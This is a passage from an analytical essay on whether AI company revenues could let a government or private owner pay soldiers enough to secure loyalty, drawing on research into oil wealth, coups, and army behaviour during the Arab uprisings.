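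At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would together take in $108 billion a year. That is enough to cover twice the cost of paying the Saudi Guard ten times good pay. But both companies ran at a loss that quarter. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue.

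Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable and puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. That would pay for Bahrain's internal forces at five times good pay, but not for the Saudi National Guard. Anthropic's reported net loss for the same six months, $80.7 billion, makes its business look far worse than it is. More than $72 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, debt that investors can exchange for shares, which rose in value as the company did.

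Much of the spending goes on computing power. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Some of this spending trains future models. An owner who stopped training them would keep more of the revenue from the current models for a while, so an AI company's losses could arguably hide a rent. But customers would probably leave as rivals released better models, so much of the training cost is the cost of keeping the asset in use. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems come to improve themselves.

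The companies have also promised much of their future income to suppliers. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at almost $800 billion over the coming decade, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Even the lower figure averages about $80 billion a year, which is more than the company now earns. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites an unconfirmed report by The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

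An AI company could instead pay for a force out of its savings. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay everyone in the Saudi Guard five times a good salary for five years. Nearly all of this money came from investors who expected the company to spend it on AI.

### What $500 billion a year would take

For one holder to collect rents of $500 billion a year, AI companies would have to sell much more, keep much more of their revenue as profit, and pass a large part of that profit to the holder. The industry would have to be far larger if the holder's share were small.

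| Holder | What the holder receives | What the AI industry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Government that owns the systems | All profits | $500 billion in profits |
| Government that taxes profits | 21 per cent, the US federal rate | $2.4 trillion in profits |
| Government that taxes sales | 10 per cent of taxed sales | $5 trillion in taxed sales |
| Private owners of a tenth of the shares | 10 per cent of profits | $5 trillion in profits, all paid out |

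Sales on this scale are possible if AI takes over a large part of office work. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that the world's knowledge work was worth $40 trillion in 2025, so $5 trillion in sales would be an eighth of that. The company's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Another twelvefold rise would bring its revenue to about $800 billion a year, and if half of that were profit, its owners would have $400 billion. But OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed between September and the end of November, which suggests that such growth can stall quickly.

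Competition may be a bigger obstacle than sales. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers, so buyers keep money that the company might otherwise have collected as rent. Makers of scarce chips could take much of the rest. A single AI company would collect large rents only if it had something customers needed that neither rivals nor suppliers could match.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how a few companies could buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics, if advanced AI continues to need huge investment and secret knowledge, and governments relax the rules to speed its development. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading models. He also thinks GDP could shrink dramatically if AI and robots replaced people. Whoever controlled the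 AI companies might then have a very large share of a smaller economy, and less money for guards than forecasts of rapid growth imply.

### A government that taxes AI firms

A government could tax AI companies without running them, but it would have to find their profits. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that multinational technology companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record their profits there. They instead propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes and that companies often charge by. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax due, and each country would collect the tax on AI use within its borders.

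Such a tax could give money to a ruler whose country has no AI industry. It would raise less than a tax on all AI sales, because Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumers and exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models to write code, many of them presumably businesses. The government would also depend on the cloud company's count, which Irwin and colleagues propose to check with audits.

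In a democracy, the legislature has to approve both the tax and the spending. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wanted a lavishly paid force would have to keep returning to Congress for money. Courts could strike down the tax or the force. AI companies could lobby against the tax or move abroad, and if they are based in another country, its government could retaliate. The existing army might also object, since a new force paid five times as much would insult its soldiers and compete with it.

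These limits are weak where a ruler already controls the legislature and the courts, though he would still need companies to keep selling in his country and soldiers to accept the new force. Taxation therefore seems more dangerous as funding for an established autocrat than as a way for an elected leader to escape control.

### A government that owns or seizes the systems

Owning an AI company would bring a government more money and require fewer people's approval to spend it. The government could take all the company's profits, and a ruler who kept them outside the ordinary budget would not need a yearly vote. Carvalho expects security concerns to draw the largest AI companies into partnerships with the state, so the government may not need to seize them outright.

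American law would make either method difficult for a president acting alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Federal law also requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government into the Treasury, and only Congress can authorise spending from it. A president would need a compliant Congress, or officials and judges who let him ignore these rules.

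A seized AI company might also lose value faster than a seized oil field. The government would need the company's engineers to stay, its chip suppliers to keep delivering and its foreign customers to trust a service that the government controlled. If any of them refused, rival companies would gain. In a country without an independent legislature or courts, foreign suppliers and customers may be the main groups that could interrupt the income.

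Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare this dependence with the early oil industry. In the twentieth century, American and British oil companies obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East and gained enough control to challenge the host states' authority. Companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres and language models, and Yew and colleagues warn that these governments could become similarly vulnerable. They acknowledge an important difference, since oil companies had to go where the oil was. An AI supplier has more choice of location, so a host government may have less power over it than an oil state had over foreign drillers.

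### A private owner

The people who control an AI company may have a right to little of its income. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the price of the first public share sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, but no right to profits.

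Other people also have power over how the company spends its money. An independent trust elects a majority of the directors, who must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even so, directors who spent company money on a private army would risk shareholder lawsuits, and a listed company must publish accounts, which would make such spending hard to hide.

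Owners face fewer limits when they spend their own fortunes. If the founders could sell their shares for $150 billion, they could in principle pay a force of 11,000 people $200,000 each a year for 68 years. But a large sale would lower the share price, and other shareholders would learn of it. It would also leave the founders with a fixed sum instead of an income that grows with AI.

The state is the most serious obstacle to a private owner with an army. It can arrest him, freeze his accounts or take the company, and its own forces are far larger than anything he could assemble quickly. Beblawi similarly expected oil owners without political power to lose their rent. Carvalho points out that AI companies could harm a country or a disfavoured business without soldiers, by denying it access to systems it had come to need. An owner with that power might prefer to make the government his ally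 and let the state's police protect him.

### Laws against private and mercenary forces

US states license private security companies to guard property and people, but the law limits private armies. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court let a state ban unauthorised military companies from drilling or parading with arms. Every state now has some legal provision against private paramilitary activity, according to Georgetown University's Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection. There is no general federal ban, and a bill introduced in 2024 to create one did not pass.

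An AI company could therefore hire licensed guards for its data centres, but its owner could not lawfully train them as soldiers and send them to control a city. A foreign workforce would be even harder to arm, because federal law bars most people on temporary visas from possessing guns. Congress has also barred the federal government from employing the Pinkerton detective company or similar organisations since 1893, the year after Pinkerton agents fought striking steelworkers at Homestead, Pennsylvania. In 1977, a federal appeals court narrowed the ban to organisations that offer quasi-military forces for hire, which would still include the kind of force discussed here.

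All these laws depend on officials willing to enforce them. State prosecutors have rarely used the bans on paramilitary groups. A governor or president who wanted such a force could also try to give its members official status.

International law would do even less to stop a ruler. The UN adopted a convention against recruiting, using, financing and training mercenaries in 1989, but it came into force only in 2001. Only about 40 states have joined, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are not among them.

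The convention's definition is narrow enough for a ruler to avoid. In an armed conflict, a mercenary is a foreigner specially recruited to fight, who does so essentially for private gain and has been promised much more than the employer's own soldiers of similar rank receive. Members of the employer's armed forces do not count. A ruler could therefore enlist foreigners in his regular army, or pay his citizens the same high wages, and stay outside the definition. Outside armed conflict, the convention covers foreigners recruited to overthrow a government or undermine a state's constitutional order or territory. It largely leaves out foreigners who protect a government from its own people.

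### Oil and AI in the Gulf

Gulf monarchies come closest to giving one ruler both oil and AI income. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs the AI company G42 and the investment company MGX, which has bought shares in OpenAI. He is also the president's brother and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, G42 and OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi with several American and Japanese partners, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. The same month, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the country's Public Investment Fund. He chairs both the company and the fund, and said in November 2026 that the fund would continue to back strategic sectors.

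A ruling family that runs the security services and owns AI companies has no outside shareholders or independent legislators to restrain it, as an American president or founder would. But so far the money has mostly moved from oil into AI. Gulf funds hold minority stakes in the leading American developers, which give them a claim on possible future profits but no control over the models. Irwin and colleagues consider G42's own models second-rate.

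The Gulf's data centres also depend on American chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Oil wells keep producing during a dispute with Washington, but a ruler who relied on AI income would need American permission to expand his data centres and replace their chips, at least until another country could supply equally good ones.

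## Has oil money protected rulers from their own armed forces?

Dictatorships have usually been harder to overthrow when their oil income was high, and they have also spent more on their armed forces. The evidence that this spending bought loyalty is weaker. High oil prices seem to have encouraged coups in countries that pump most of their oil on land. Researchers have also had to rely on national military budgets, from which they can learn little about what individual soldiers earn.

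Theory can't settle the question, because a larger income lets a ruler pay his soldiers more but also gives them more to seize. Political scientists and economists have therefore compared many countries over several decades.

### Oil, democracy and repression

Specialists on the Middle East had long suspected that oil helps authoritarian rulers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and asked whether its fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score.

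Fuel exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries, and not only in the Middle East. Nigeria's fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of its GDP. According to Ross's main estimate, a country at that level would score about 1.6 points lower on democracy than a similar country with no fuel exports.

One explanation Ross considers is a "repression effect". Citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their governments can afford enough internal security to stop them. He gives two reasons oil might lead to larger forces. The ruler may want protection from the public. Or the oil may lie in a region where an ethnic or religious minority lives, and the government may send troops when disputes over it turn violent. In that case the ruler is paying to fight a conflict, and his soldiers may be no more loyal as a result.

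Ross's examples include the Republic of Congo, where an oil boom in the 1990s paid for larger armed forces and a special presidential guard. The shah of Iran also spent much of his oil income on the military, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979.

A democracy score is a poor guide to whether soldiers obey the ruler, because a general who has seized power and a civilian dictator with an obedient army can receive the same score.

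Bellin, in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004), notes that only two of the 21 countries in the Middle East and North Africa were then electoral democracies, one fewer than in 1972, although the number worldwide had nearly doubled. She argues that the region's rulers had security forces willing and able to suppress democratic movements, partly because of money. An army may fall apart when the government stops paying it, as happened in parts of Africa, but income from oil, gas and foreign aid kept many Middle Eastern forces paid.

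Bellin compares cases and does not estimate how much the money contributed. She also credits foreign support, officers' personal ties to rulers and the weakness of popular movements, so her account does not show that pay alone would have kept these forces loyal.

Repression may also explain only part of why oil states last. Smith (2004), in *Oil wealth and regime survival in the developing world, 1960-1999*, found that repression did not account for the link between oil and long-lasting regimes. Any such test can understate repression, however, because a feared police force may rarely need to arrest anyone.

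### Does oil strengthen autocracy at all?

Oil states differ from other countries in ways that change slowly or not at all, such as their colonial history. Researchers can control for these differences by comparing each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo took this objection much further in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using records that go back to the nineteenth century. They compared each country with itself over time and found no evidence that growing oil wealth made it less democratic or less likely to become a democracy. In one test, oil seemed to make democracy more likely.

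Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, reworked that test and found that its result depended on the method. Oil's apparent benefit for democracy largely disappeared when they used the logarithm of oil income, which gives a doubling of oil income the same weight in a poor country as in a rich one. The test also had to leave out every country that never changed between dictatorship and democracy, which reduced the sample from 165 countries to 80 and excluded many with high oil incomes.

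Even so, Wright and colleagues, like Haber and Menaldo, found no clear sign that a rise in a dictatorship's oil income makes democracy less likely.

Studies of democracy miss many coups, however, because the new government is often as authoritarian as the old one. Army officers overthrew the kings of Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969, and both countries remained dictatorships. Wright and colleagues list 57 collapses of authoritarian regimes, including these two, that a widely used index of political change does not register. Oil could therefore protect a ruler from his officers even if it does nothing to prevent democracy.

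### Protection from rival dictators

Wright and colleagues studied 114 countries from 1947 to 2007 and separated dictatorships that gave way to democracy from those that gave way to another dictatorship. In an average year, 2.2 per cent of dictatorships became democracies, and 2.4 per cent fell to a new dictatorship.

Dictatorships became less likely to fall to a new dictatorship when their oil income rose. The main estimate implies that doubling oil income would lower the average yearly risk from 2.4 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. Over twenty years, this risk would drop from 38 per cent to 32 per cent. A tenfold rise in oil income would reduce the twenty-year risk to about 20 per cent, which is still substantial.

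The estimated effect is only slightly smaller when the Middle East and North Africa are excluded. It seems strongest in a regime's first ten years, when a new ruler has had little time to win his officers' trust, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

One problem is that political stability can raise oil income, because companies invest more readily in a country that looks safe. Angola's oil income rose steadily after the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi died in 2002, although its known reserves did not. Higher world prices were part of the reason, but Wright and colleagues suspect that expectations of peace also helped.

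They tried to remove this influence by using a country's oil reserves five years earlier to predict its income. The estimated protection fell by 15 to 22 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and was no longer statistically significant. If oil had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large in 11 to 14 per cent of samples. The result became significant again when they left out Libya and Chad, where reserves and income were unusually related.

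Wright and colleagues also found that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces when oil income rises, and suggest this may deter coups. In their 2014 Good Authority article, *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, they write more confidently that oil wealth makes it easier to buy the military's support.

That is plausible, but they counted collapses of whole regimes, which are not the same as coups. Their count includes the Iranian revolution, which the army did not lead. It leaves out the 1989 coup in Paraguay, in which General Andrés Rodríguez overthrew President Alfredo Stroessner, because the regime survived the change of leader. Cases like Stroessner's matter a great deal to a ruler who wants to know whether money will protect him personally.

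The Good Authority article contrasts the unstable Central African Republic with oil-rich Gabon, which had lived under a single dictatorship since independence. In August 2023, the head of Gabon's presidential guard led a coup that ended that dictatorship.

### Oil on land and oil at sea

Earlier researchers had found no link between oil and coups. Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, used new data that separated onshore from offshore production, and found that increases in the oil price promoted coups in countries that produced mainly onshore and prevented them in countries that produced mainly offshore. A 2014 working-paper version, which covered 172 countries from 1900 to 2012, found the same contrast.

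Price changes are useful for this kind of test because most rulers have little influence over the world price of oil. They have more control over production, and a ruler who fears a coup might pump more oil to pay his soldiers, which could make it look as though oil had caused the danger.

Nordvik thinks the likely explanation is that onshore oil leads rulers to build up their armies. Thieves, rebels and neighbouring states can reach wells and pipelines on land, so a ruler who depends on onshore oil has reason to keep a large force nearby. But an army that can protect distant oil fields may also be able to overthrow him. Offshore platforms are easier to defend, so they give him less reason to expand the army.

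A rise in the oil price is therefore more dangerous for a ruler whose oil is onshore, because the extra money tempts a larger army that has a better chance of seizing it. A ruler with offshore oil gets the same extra money but has less need to strengthen the army that might take it from him.

Iraq fits this explanation. It produces nearly all its oil on land, and army officers took part in successful coups there in 1958, 1963 and 1968. But Saudi Arabia and Kuwait also produce most of their oil on land, and the same families have ruled them throughout the oil era. The location of oil may change the risk of a coup, but it does not determine whether one happens.

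Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, found a similar pattern in fighting between governments and rebels. They studied 132 countries from 1962 to 2009, measured each country's onshore and offshore oil production relative to its economy, and tested whether changes in the world oil price caused conflict to escalate. They counted an escalation when a peaceful country entered a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, or when a country at peace or in a smaller conflict entered a war with at least 1,000.

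Andersen and colleagues found no clear effect of price changes when they treated all oil alike. When they separated onshore from offshore oil, they found that a price rise made escalation more likely in onshore producers and less likely in offshore producers. The table gives their estimates for a large producer of each kind after a price rise of about 29 per cent (one standard deviation in their data).

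| Effect of the price rise | Iraq, mainly onshore | Azerbaijan, mainly offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escalation | Up 3 percentage points | Down 1.6 percentage points |
| Change relative to the country's average chance | Up 28% | Down 39% |
| Number of active rebel groups | Up 0.04 | Down 0.03 |

By one estimate, a rise in oil prices starts to make conflict more likely when more than about 38 per cent of a country's oil is produced onshore.

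Andersen and colleagues attribute the difference to who can get the money. Rebels can steal onshore oil or extort its producers, whereas offshore revenue goes almost entirely to the central government. They also found that oil price rises strengthened rebels much more in countries with onshore production and documented oil looting.

In Angola, offshore production doubled at the end of the 1990s. The government borrowed against future oil income, bought weapons abroad and in 1999 launched an offensive that destroyed the UNITA rebels' ability to fight as a conventional army. In Indonesia, by contrast, large onshore discoveries in Aceh and high prices in the 1970s helped a separatist movement grow. The government defeated it only around 1980, when prices had begun to fall.

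These findings support the idea that the location of oil matters, but they do not confirm Nordvik's explanation for coups. Andersen and colleagues argue that onshore oil strengthens a ruler's enemies, while Nordvik argues that it leads him to strengthen his army. Both could be true, since a ruler who faces richer rebels needs more soldiers. But a civil war could also cause a coup in other ways, for example if officers blamed the ruler for their defeats. The Angolan government also used offshore income to build up its military, although it was already fighting a war.

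Countries with offshore oil may also respond differently to high prices for reasons unrelated to where their wells are. Norway, for instance, also has strong institutions. Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of those institutions on Norway's usual level of conflict, but not their effect on how Norway responds to a price rise.

### Discovering oil before producing it

An oil field can take years to develop, so after a discovery soldiers can expect the ruler to become richer, but he has no new money yet to pay them. If they expect him to spend it on a rival guard force, they may attempt a coup while they are still strong. Once production begins, he can afford either to pay them or to protect himself from them. Hans-Inge Langø, Curtis Bell and Scott Wolford separate these stages in *Oil Discovery, Oil Production, and Coups d'État* (2022), which starts from a bargaining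 model.

Brausmann and Grieg (2023) found that giant oil and gas discoveries have made dictators safer overall. In their model, the ruler and the opposition both invest in weapons, and the opposition chooses when to attack. A discovery makes the opposition wait longer and lowers its chance of success. To test this, they compared how long dictators stayed in power with the timing of giant discoveries. Large discoveries more than doubled a dictator's remaining time in power and reduced his risk of overthrow by 30 to 50 per cent.

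This effect is larger than the one Wright and colleagues estimate for a doubling of oil income, but a giant discovery may increase a country's expected income by much more than that. A ruler may also be able to borrow against the discovery, as Angola's government did, and start paying people before the oil flows. The timing of discoveries is partly luck, which helps separate cause from effect. But companies choose where to explore, and they may avoid countries where they expect a coup.

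Brausmann and Grieg's model describes an opposition in general, so their result doesn't show that discoveries make a ruler's own soldiers more loyal. Soldiers might still be dangerous in the years before production starts, even if the ruler's overall risk from opponents falls.

### Do larger military budgets prevent coups?

Rulers who fear coups tend to spend more on their armies, which makes the effect of the spending hard to measure. Suppose one ruler faces a 10 per cent yearly risk of a coup and spends enough to reduce it to 6 per cent, while another faces a 2 per cent risk and spends very little. The first ruler's spending has worked, but he is still three times as likely to face a coup as the second. Someone who compared only budgets and coups might conclude that military spending causes coups.

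In the 2000s, the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler compared the army to a protection racket. They found that governments facing a high risk of a coup increase military spending, so soldiers can profit from the threat of a coup without carrying one out.

Gabriel Leon's *Loyalty for Sale?* (2014) compares successful coups with failed ones, because whether a coup succeeds depends partly on luck. Leon found that military spending rose more after successful coups, which suggests that soldiers sometimes seize power to get more money. He also found that coups were more likely when military spending was low as a share of GDP.

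If soldiers rebel over money, a ruler may be able to prevent some coups by paying them more. Leon's comparison is better evidence of what soldiers do after taking power than of how much it would have cost to stop them. Countries with low military spending may also have more coups for other reasons, such as weak governments that struggle to collect taxes. But rulers who fear a coup often spend more on the military, which would tend to hide any benefit, so the true effect of spending could be larger than it appears.

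### Ruling families and foreign protectors

The Gulf monarchies may owe their survival less to oil than to how their ruling families share power. In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb traces this arrangement to Kuwait in 1938, when the ruling Al-Sabah family replaced merchants in the administration with relatives. Other Gulf dynasties later did the same. The ruler's relatives typically run the defence, interior and foreign ministries, and a prince unhappy with his position can receive a government post as compensation.

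This protects the family from its army because officers planning a coup have to get past princes with authority over the armed forces. Those princes would probably lose both their share in power and their income if the monarchy fell.

Herb points out that the monarchies of Iran, Iraq and Libya also had oil but did not share power within the family in this way, and all three fell. Jordan and Morocco have kept their monarchies with very little oil. Oil money was therefore not enough to save a monarchy, and it was not always necessary.

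There are too few monarchies to separate the effects of oil and family rule with much confidence. The two may also work together, since oil income makes it easier to satisfy many princes. Family rule does not always protect the person on the throne. Saudi princes removed King Saud in 1964, and Qatar's crown prince overthrew his father in 1995, though both families stayed in power.

Oil can also bring a ruler foreign protection. Lee (2021), in *Petro-friends*, argues that leaders are more likely to survive when foreign companies own the oil sector, and that foreign ownership leads to more military interventions. Governments presumably have more reason to defend a ruler when their companies' investments depend on him. Some of the safety that cross-country studies attribute to oil money may therefore come from foreign soldiers rather than from how well the ruler pays his own.

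### From military budgets to soldiers' pay

The size of a military budget does not show how much goes to pay, which can make soldiers more content, and how much goes to weapons, which can make a coup easier. A ruler who added $5 billion a year to the budget of a 200,000-strong army could give every soldier a $25,000 raise or spend it all on tanks, and the budget would rise by the same amount.

Wright and colleagues come closest to separating these possibilities. They found that oil income raised military spending even when they controlled for the number of military personnel, so oil-rich dictatorships seem to spend more per soldier. But the extra money could have gone to aircraft, barracks or corrupt contracts for generals instead of ordinary soldiers' wages.

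Many enforcers also work outside the armed forces. Interior ministries usually pay the police, and rulers may fund intelligence agencies or palace guards from secret budgets. A ruler could make these people rich without changing official military spending much. If they then protected him from the army, researchers might find that oil prevents coups but not see who received the money.

Cross-country studies also record whether governments fell or fighting broke out, but not whether soldiers obeyed orders. An army can leave a ruler in office for decades and still refuse an order to shoot at a crowd.

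A ruler with very large AI revenues could probably offer pay outside the range of this evidence. In the simplified example with rents of $500 billion a year, the loyalty wage was $726,000 per soldier. Oil states have bought their armies expensive weapons, but none is known to have paid a whole army anything close to that.

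## Do well-paid soldiers obey orders to fire on their own people?

Good pay seems to make soldiers more willing to defend a ruler against a mass protest, but it does not guarantee that they will. Privileged armies have shot at crowds in some years and held their fire in others. Soldiers also care who is in the crowd and whether the ruler is likely to stay in power. Money may help a ruler more in recruitment, if it attracts people who are already willing to shoot.

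When a protest grows too large for the police, as it did in Tunisia, the ruler needs the army. Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), compares the Arab uprisings of 2011 and finds that armies differed in their willingness to stop the crowds but rarely lacked the means.

### Privileged armies in 2011

According to Bellin, generals who are ordered to shoot want good salaries and equipment, but they also want to keep their troops disciplined and their army respected. Shooting a large, peaceful crowd puts discipline and respect at risk, especially if the protesters resemble the soldiers. Even a general who cares only about money might refuse, because he could lose control of his troops.

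Bellin expects officers to be more willing to shoot when they owe their careers to the ruler through family, sect or corruption, because they could lose everything if he fell. Officers who rose on merit can more easily imagine a career under the next government.

Tunisia's army was neglected, so Egypt is a better test of whether pay works. The Egyptian army ran a large business empire under President Hosni Mubarak's protection, which gave it good reason to save him. But on 31 January 2011 a military spokesman announced on state television that the army would not use force against the protesters, and Mubarak resigned in February.

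Nepstad (2016) points out that Mubarak had enriched the military, while his son Gamal, whom many Egyptians expected to succeed him, threatened its assets. In 2011, the officers could therefore protect their income without protecting Mubarak, and perhaps more safely. In 2013, the same army, which still had privileges to defend, deposed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and took part in a crackdown that killed hundreds of his supporters.

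In Bahrain, the army fired on protesters. The royal family and nearly all the soldiers were Sunni Muslims, while about 70 per cent of the population and most of the protesters were Shia. Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 troops to help, and the United Arab Emirates sent 500 police. The soldiers had secure jobs in a rich monarchy, but they also had little in common with the protesters and strong reason to think the king would stay in power. Pay may have contributed, but we can't tell from this case how much.

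Syria's President Bashar al-Assad relied on a similar division in 2011. Most of his soldiers were Sunni, like most of the population, so he sent units made up entirely of Alawis, his family's minority group.

*Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) compares military defections during the Arab uprisings and identifies ten factors that make them more or less likely. Nepstad considers two especially influential, namely whether troops receive economic or political benefits from the regime and whether they think the regime is fragile, which they judge partly by how foreign governments respond.

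A 2012 student thesis by Tofalvi statistically tested a sample of 48 cases and found that armies with a privileged position were considerably more loyal. This is some of the most direct evidence that privileges help. But rulers tend to give privileges to people they already trust, so the comparison could overstate how much the privileges increased loyalty.

### One army, two responses

Algeria's army has been powerful and well rewarded for decades, which makes it easier to separate the effect of privileges from other influences. In 1988 the army killed hundreds of people while putting down riots. In 1992 it cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, and more than 200,000 people died in the civil war that followed. But after mass protests against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika began in February 2019, the army's chief of staff demanded the president's removal, and Bouteflika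 resigned on 2 April. The protests continued for almost another year, and soldiers never fired on the protesters.

*Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) surveyed soldiers while this was happening. Grewal recruited Algerians through Facebook advertisements and asked whether they had served in the military. He removed people who gave inconsistent answers or did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal, which left 2,235 respondents, about a third of them on active duty.

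Grewal asked respondents what the military would do if ordered to repress the protesters. He did not ask what they would do themselves, partly because they might hide their intentions and partly because soldiers tend to act on what they expect other soldiers to do. About 74 per cent thought the military would refuse, and 10.5 per cent thought it would obey.

In an experiment within the survey, Grewal randomly assigned 1,659 respondents to read one of four short statements, or none, before they answered. The first repeated the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers. Conscripts who read it were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, but volunteers who read it were about 8 points less likely. Grewal suggests that the chant may have reminded volunteers how much they differed from the protesters.

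Officers who read another statement, that the opposition wanted democratic control over the armed forces, became more likely to expect repression. It did not change the expectations of ordinary soldiers, who gained little from the army's political power. A reminder that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, supported the government lowered expectations of restraint by about 7 points. A statement about the United Nations' support for the protests had no effect.

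The officers' reaction is good evidence that privileges can make people more willing to repress, provided they think the protesters will take those privileges away. In Algeria few of them expected that, since only about 20 per cent of respondents had heard of the opposition's demand. The army also abandoned Bouteflika but kept its own position, much as the Egyptian army had done with Mubarak.

Violence by protesters would probably have made repression easier. Respondents who saw the protests as completely peaceful were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, and among senior officers the difference was about 35 points. But the figure for senior officers comes from only 70 people, and soldiers who dislike repression may be more inclined to describe a protest as peaceful. The sample also left out soldiers without internet access, who were probably poorer.

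Most of the benefits in armies like Algeria's go to the top ranks, so a general who wants to obey an order to fire has to rely on privates who have less to lose. A ruler with AI wealth could afford to pay the privates well too. Few rulers have tried this on a large scale, but the Algerian results suggest that well-paid privates might react to a threat to their income as the officers did.

### Conscripts and volunteers

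A ruler with enough money could also make an army more willing to shoot by hiring volunteers instead of drafting conscripts. Zoltan Barany, a political scientist who has studied how armies respond to revolutions, told KGOU (2016), an Oklahoma radio station, that conscripts are much less likely than volunteers to shoot people. Conscripts come from the same families and neighbourhoods as the protesters and soon return to them.

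Protesters seem to expect less repression from conscripts. In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) reminded some Algerians during the 2019 protests that most of their country's soldiers were conscripts. Those who were reminded expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. Cebul and Grewal also compared countries from 1945 to 2013 and found that a nonviolent campaign was about twice as likely to begin in a given year if the army used conscripts. They controlled for other likely causes, but countries with conscription may still differ in other ways that affect protest.

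If this is right, a ruler who replaces conscripts with well-paid volunteers may face fewer protests, and his soldiers' obedience may never be tested. But buying off the army as an institution could make protests more likely. *The military before the march* (2024) argues that nonviolent resistance is more likely to emerge in autocracies where military and political leaders have struck a "grand bargain", because the armies in these countries are cohesive and have their own interests. Protesters may hope that such an army will abandon the ruler to save itself.

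It is hard to tell from past protests how often soldiers would refuse to fire, because rulers can keep unreliable units in their barracks. Algeria never sent its regular army to confront the 2019 protesters. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) uses daily records of events to study whether soldiers with close ties to society avoid violence, and whether rulers who expect this avoid deploying them. A ruler who deploys only his most trusted units will see little open refusal, but he may not have enough of those units to stop a large uprising.

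Barany thinks the unity of the armed forces is probably the most important influence on how they respond to a revolution. His study *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* describes several possible divisions, including those between elite and regular units, between senior and junior officers, and between the army and other security organisations. Selective pay could worsen any of these. If a ruler pays his palace guard ten times as much as his infantry, the infantry may side with the crowd even if the guard is willing to shoot.

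### Why a late pay rise is worth less

On 4 December 2024, as rebels advanced through northern Syria, Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for his soldiers. Enab Baladi's *Al-Assad raises soldiers’ salaries by 50%* (2024) reports that the decree applied to the fixed salaries of soldiers covered by the military service law. The rise excluded conscripts, according to The New Arab's *Syrian regime increases army salaries as rebels call on Alawis to defect* (2024). The rebels captured the city of Hama the next day, and Assad's government fell on 8 December.

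The raise was small in absolute terms. Syrian civil servants earned about $20 to $40 a month before a 50 per cent increase in February 2024, according to The Media Line's *Bashar Assad Orders 50% Wage Increase for Syrians*. If soldiers earned about the same, the December decree was worth $15 to $30 a month. The February increase, which also covered the military, was the tenth since the civil war began in 2011, and inflation had kept eroding the gains.

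Assad's soldiers were fighting an armed rebellion by then, so we can't infer from the collapse whether they would have shot at a peaceful crowd. It does illustrate a problem with promising soldiers higher pay during a crisis, because they can collect it only if the ruler survives.

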